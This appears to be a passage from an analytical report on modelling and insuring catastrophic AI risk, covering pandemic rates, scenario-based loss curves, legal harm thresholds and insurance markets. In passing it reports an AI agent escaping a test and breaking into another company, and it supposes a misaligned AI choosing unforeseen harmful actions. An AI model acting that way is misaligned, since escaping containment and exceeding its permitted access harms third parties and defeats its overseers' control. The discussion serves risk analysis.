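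It is unclear whether other insurers have changed their models or prices because of the breach. The breach is of little direct use as loss data because it had one main victim. It is more useful as a near miss, since the same behaviour directed at a cloud provider could have affected many insured companies.

### AI and deliberately released pathogens

The pandemic curves from Metabiota and Ginkgo exclude deliberate release, so they include no rate of deliberate attacks that AI could raise. It is unclear whether any pandemic modeller has since added such a rate or changed one because of AI. The closest published entry is in CyberCube's AI catalogue, where Laux and colleagues list "Biological Agent/Design" among possible physical harms but give no frequency or loss for it.

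A trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work could supply one of the missing inputs. Suppose three of 75 novices complete a task without AI and six of another 75 complete it with AI. AI appears to double the success rate, but with so few successes the true ratio could plausibly range from about 0.5 to nearly 8. The ratio would also apply only to the tasks in the trial and to people like the participants, not to experienced scientists. The trial would not measure how many people want to cause a pandemic.

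Even an exact ratio would be of little use without a starting rate. On the revised pandemic curve, natural outbreaks that kill more than 220 million people have a yearly chance of about 0.1%. Suppose that AI triples the rate of deliberate releases on that scale:

| Yearly rate of such releases before AI | Total yearly chance before AI | Total yearly chance after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.103% |
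| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The same tripling barely changes the total chance in the first row but doubles it in the last. A trial cannot show which row is right, because that depends on how often people would attempt a release and succeed without AI. A convincing finding that AI gave no help would be easier to use, because the modeller could leave the rate unchanged whatever its starting value, at least until a more capable model came out.

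## Attempts to draw loss curves for frontier AI

A modeller who adds AI to a cyber or pandemic model can start from an existing event set, but there is none for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The fullest proposal for building one is *Dark Speculation*, in which Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost.

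### One team writes, another estimates

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined events. An imagined event has not happened, but somebody has described it in enough detail for others to estimate its cost. They describe unimagined events with the Latin phrase *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Events can only move towards the observed group. An AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company was an imagined event until the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Given enough time, every possible catastrophe would happen and so be observed. Scenario writing is meant to identify them before they happen.

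One round of the process has five steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a scenario in which AI contributes to a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate the scenario's yearly rate and average loss.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into a "process-knowable risk estimate".
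5. It publishes the scenario and the estimates, then starts the next round.

The underlying model adds two terms to the compound Poisson process that catastrophe modellers already use. For a category of risk *k*, the running total at time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = α*t* + σ*w*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)).

The first term is a steady trend, and the second is continuous random fluctuation. The bracket represents the catastrophes, which arrive at a constant average rate λ and have an average loss ξ. This is a Lévy process, so the catastrophes, or jumps, can be analysed separately from the trend and the fluctuation. Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on the jumps, so their estimate leaves out gradual harms, however large.

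For catastrophes, the estimate is the rate times the average loss for observed events, plus the same product for imagined ones. For observed events, the rate is the number of events divided by the years of observation, so three catastrophes that cost $6 billion in total over ten years contribute $0.6 billion a year. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers. With invented figures, their answers might look like this:

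| Imagined category | Yearly rate | Average loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of transport systems | 0.010 | $10bn | $0.1bn |
| Long failure of a power grid | 0.002 | $100bn | $0.2bn |
| Release of a new pathogen | 0.001 | $200bn | $0.2bn |

This is an ordinary event set, with an average annual loss of $0.5 billion. The formula for the largest loss in a year gives a 0.30% chance of a loss of at least $100 billion, and the 1-in-200 loss is $10 billion. Carpenter and colleagues work mainly with the mean and variance of losses, but a modeller could draw the whole curve.

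### What the mathematics establishes

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who writes no scenarios. This analyst sees every observed event and has a probability π of noticing each imagined category anyway. If π is zero, the analyst relies on past events alone. Relative to the underwriters' figures, the analyst's average annual loss is wrong by

the sum over categories of (π − 1) × λ × ξ.

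If π is 0.2 for every category in the table, the analyst counts only $0.1 billion of the $0.5 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If each event cost exactly the average for its category, the standard deviation of the yearly total would be about $7.8 billion, but the analyst would estimate $3.5 billion.

The algebra is right, but the formula measures how far the analyst's estimate is from the underwriters' estimate, not from the true average. Suppose the underwriters overstated every rate tenfold. The true average would be $0.05 billion, much closer to the analyst's $0.1 billion than to the underwriters' $0.5 billion, but the formula would still show the analyst as $0.4 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the analyst cannot estimate imagined losses better than the underwriters can. They allow for errors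 in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average zero, so the errors widen the spread without changing the mean.

The same framework supports their advice to keep the two teams independent, work on several categories at once, and write detailed scenarios.

Keeping the underwriters independent of the scenario writers guards against panic. Suppose the writers raise the loss in a scenario from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the underwriters leave the rate at 0.1% a year, the scenario's contribution to the expected annual loss rises from $0.1 billion to $1 billion. If they think the worse version is a tenth as likely, the contribution stays at $0.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues assume that sceptical underwriters behave in the second way, and give a condition under which this improves the estimate. The condition cannot hold as printed, because it requires a quantity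 they have defined as negative to exceed a positive one. They presumably mean the size of the fall in the rate. They also consider underwriters who are as frightened as the writers. One exaggerated scenario could then push a regulator into banning or delaying a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates dilute it.

The case for using several categories is that the estimate averages the rounds within a category, while the first scenario in a new category adds its whole contribution. If nine grid scenarios each come out at $0.2 billion a year and a tenth comes out at $0.3 billion, the figure for grids rises only to $0.21 billion. However, one of the formulas adds the rounds within a category instead of averaging them. Ten scenarios worth $0.2 billion a year each give $0.2 billion if they are averaged as ten views of one risk, and $2 billion if they are added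 as ten different events.

More detailed scenarios make the underwriters' loss estimates less noisy, which in the model affects only the variance. The model omits a drawback of this detail. A scenario that fixes the city, the day and the hour is easier to price, but the chance of exactly that event is close to zero. The underwriters would need to estimate the rate of a class of similar events, and the scenario does not define how wide that class is.

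Detailed scenarios are also useful for what Carpenter and colleagues call mitigation. The most useful scenarios contain a pivotal action, without which the catastrophe would not have happened, because a government or company can then look for ways to prevent that action.

Two further results concern how long the agency should keep writing scenarios. Scenario writing is most useful in the early rounds, before conventional analysts begin to notice the same dangers, and the agency should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. Few people would dispute either result, but the second is hard to apply because the value of the next round depends on a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

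### The Treasury's terrorism exercise

Carpenter and colleagues cite a precedent from the US Treasury's programme under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In its 2024 data call, the Treasury described a hypothetical bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and required insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in the affected area.

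The exercise shows that a government can get an industry to estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. But the Treasury asked only how much the attack would cost, not how likely it was, so the exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of the proposed method. Insurers know which buildings and employees they cover near a given street corner, but they would have no comparable exposure data for many AI scenarios.

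Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the full process for AI, which would involve writing a set of AI scenarios, sending it to underwriters and comparing their answers. They suggest that the best way to find out whether the process is useless would be to run it. A small trial could quickly test whether two groups of underwriters who read the same scenario give rates within a factor of ten of each other.

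### Rates from experts and tests

Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities instead of using scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate was 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. These probabilities correspond to return periods of 333, 67 and 250 years.

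These figures give one point on a loss curve. They don't show how fast the curve falls beyond 100,000 deaths, which matters more than the choice between 0.3% and 1.5%. If the rate fell in inverse proportion to the death toll, a baseline of 0.3% would imply a yearly chance of about 0.00014% for an event that kills 220 million people. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the death toll, the chance would be about 0.006%, nearly fifty times higher. The survey also records opinions about events with almost no precedent, although it has the advantage of stating those opinions as numbers.

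*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses AI test results to estimate the damage from cyber attacks. Each of its nine attack models estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does, the same inputs vendors use for the rates and losses in an event set. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, judged how a given test score would change each input, and a simulation combined their answers. This connects test scores to expected damage, but the connection consists of judgements, and the simulated experts may repeat one another's errors.

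### Severity thresholds without a probability

Lawmakers and AI companies have set thresholds for severe harm without saying how likely losses of that size are. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The act defines these as "foreseeable and material" risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident of certain kinds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

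Dividing the money by the number of people shows how each threshold trades one against the other:

| Threshold | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1bn | $20m |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 100 or more | at least $1bn | $10m |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | thousands | hundreds of billions | about $20m to $450m |

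The range for OpenAI assumes that "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $900 billion. The New York figure is close to the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. At that value, the other two set the money threshold higher than the casualty threshold. All three count a serious injury the same as a death. Probably nobody chose the numbers as a price for a life, but they determine which incidents qualify.

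California's threshold counts deaths and property damage separately, so an attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would not meet it. At $10 million per death, that attack would cost about $1.5 billion in total, almost three times as much as one that met the threshold by killing 51 people and did no other damage.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses a 50-death line, but pairs it with a yearly probability, so an engineer can calculate whether a plant passes. A developer in California has to judge whether a risk is "material". OpenAI's framework bases its levels on what a model can do, and it also gives no yearly probability of severe harm. Such rules are easier to write and follow when nobody can estimate the rate of severe harm, but two developers with the same model could reach opposite conclusions even if neither makes a calculation error.

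### What insurers exclude, cover and propose

Insurance contracts mostly don't contain the missing probabilities, even though insurers have to put a price on risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI, the same "silent" cover that caused trouble with cyber attacks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

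Many insurers have responded by withdrawing coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed clauses that have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Exclusions clarify what a policy covers, but they don't produce loss data or a price for the risk.

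A smaller group of insurers sells cover that names AI. In the survey by Leung and colleagues, Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance deteriorates, Armilla on false outputs and Coalition on deepfakes. The survey is based on what insurers advertise, and a court might read the contracts differently. According to Trout and colleagues, the largest limits are $50 million, which is 5% of the damage at which California's definition begins. These policies also tend to exclude failures of the AI model's provider. Three providers account for over 80% of the market, so the exclusion removes the risk of many policyholders claiming at once, which is what a catastrophe model would be built to measure.

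Leung and colleagues list six conditions for a risk to be insurable. Losses should be random, their probability and size should be possible to estimate, they should be independent, the largest possible loss should be limited, customers should be able to afford the premium, and nobody should cause the loss on purpose or become careless because of the cover. An error by one company's chatbot can meet most of these conditions. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would fail at least the conditions on estimation and independence, and possibly all six.

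How large a loss private insurers could bear is uncertain. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private capacity without exceeding it, and that larger ones would be nearly uninsurable. Elsewhere they put the limit at $50 billion. They don't derive either figure. Private insurers paid about $43 billion for Hurricane Katrina and buy protection against storms several times larger, so the limit cannot simply be a shortage of money in the industry. It more plausibly reflects how much capital insurers would commit to a risk they cannot model, given the small premiums that AI cover now brings in.

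For larger losses, Trout and colleagues propose several layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual (an insurer that the AI developers own together), then catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. The proposal is based on American nuclear power, where insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry as a whole covers about another $13 billion, and the government backs losses beyond that. Far fewer companies build frontier models than operate reactors. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion after one accident, possibly when investors were least willing to lend to any of them.

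Catastrophe bonds would add little at first. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and investors couldn't price one until someone had estimated the expected loss.

An insurer that shares in the losses also has a reason to prevent them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs this incentive against moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. He concludes that insurance for frontier AI could reduce harm on balance, but probably not if governments leave it to the market. He prefers a narrow legal requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, designed so that they form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and cannot insure themselves through subsidiaries. Such an insurer could see every developer's near misses, but it would have no competitor's estimates to check its own against.

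Trout and colleagues warn that the lack of a plan could make a disaster worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of US output over five years. But by their own figures, the lives and property lost in 2001 were worth about $56 billion and the total loss was about $150 billion, 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of $270 billion. A loss of trillions would require something that did not happen in 2001, such as a collapse in AI investment, which they think is possible.

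### Objections and replies

**Events missing from the curve.** For AI, the events that a loss curve leaves out may be the most important ones. Carpenter and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They argue that writing scenarios reduces the number of unknown events, though it can't eliminate them, and that even biased writers contribute something. Established catastrophe models also miss events, such as the Northridge earthquake, which occurred on an unmapped fault.

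The reply is reasonable for accidents but weaker for a deliberate adversary, who could read the catalogue and choose something not on it. Carpenter and colleagues concede that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might prefer harmful actions that nobody had imagined, so some scenarios would have to stay secret. That conflicts with the step in which the agency publishes the catalogue. Carpenter and colleagues also note that people who have worked through a long list of scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. A modeller could at least include a row for unlisted events and show how the curve changes with the rate assumed for them.

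No AI system has caused a loss of $50 billion in a single event since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. As with cyber catastrophes, a few years without such a loss are weak evidence that the risk is low, because even at a 10% yearly chance, there would have been a 66% chance of seeing none in four years. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where they say insurers priced accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data, thanks to engineers who inspected the plants. Inspection can replace some loss data, but a reactor has a fixed design and a known worst accident, and the early record could confirm only the rates of smaller incidents.

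Estimated rates of AI catastrophes could go out of date quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to estimates used by Trout and colleagues, and claims data can take a year or more to reach an insurer's models. At that pace, task length grows eightfold in a year. Nobody has shown that the rate of catastrophes grows at the same pace. If it did, an event with a rate of 0.1% a year in January would have an average rate of about 0.34% over the following twelve months, and an annual policy priced on the January rate would be too cheap by a factor of more than three.

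Trout and colleagues would therefore price AI cover mainly from repeated tests of the system, its safeguards and how heavily the customer uses it, giving past claims little weight. They have some evidence that usage matters. By their company's index, incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5 times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The index also counts incidents of very different sizes, and Trout and colleagues believe that the worst ones are becoming more costly, so an insurer could receive fewer claims per customer while its risk of very large losses grows.

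Some experts think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. On the Lloyd's scale of lost output, extinction would count as a loss of about $650 trillion. If its annual probability were 0.01%, it would add $65 billion to the average annual loss, about as much as AIR's 2013 estimate for all insured catastrophes worldwide. At 0.001%, it would add $6.5 billion. The average annual loss would therefore depend mostly on a guess at this probability.

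The mathematics of *Dark Speculation* avoids the problem by assuming a finite average loss per event. For a power law, that requires an exponent above 1. The results on variance require an exponent above 2, but two of the three cyber vendors' curves imply exponents of 1.3 and 1.5. There is no agreement on the exponent for AI. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) derives heavy-tailed losses from a system that suddenly jumps into a harmful state, but its proof assumes that a quantity shrinks as losses grow, and that quantity increases in the formula that follows.

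Extinction is better reported as a separate probability than as a monetary loss, although a published cap on losses would make the calculation workable. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they argue that insuring the smaller disasters that might precede it could make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators that anybody can write a scenario in which the world ends, and that the existence of such a scenario is not a reason for the strictest possible rule.

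Multiplying guesses gives a result that looks more precise than it is. Suppose a modeller estimates the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage per attack, and each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly seven in either direction. If all three err the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 27. Vendors of cyber catastrophe models have far more data, yet their estimates of the loss at a given return period still differ by a factor of two to four.

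Defenders of the method reply that people who refuse to estimate a risk still act on an implicit estimate. A developer who releases a model has decided that the risk is low enough, and a stated rate lets others challenge that decision. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but not for publishing a single figure. If five underwriters gave a scenario yearly rates of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the average would be 0.22%, mostly because of the highest estimate, while the median would be 0.01%. These figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, so a reader who saw only the average would have a very different view of the risk from one who saw only the median.
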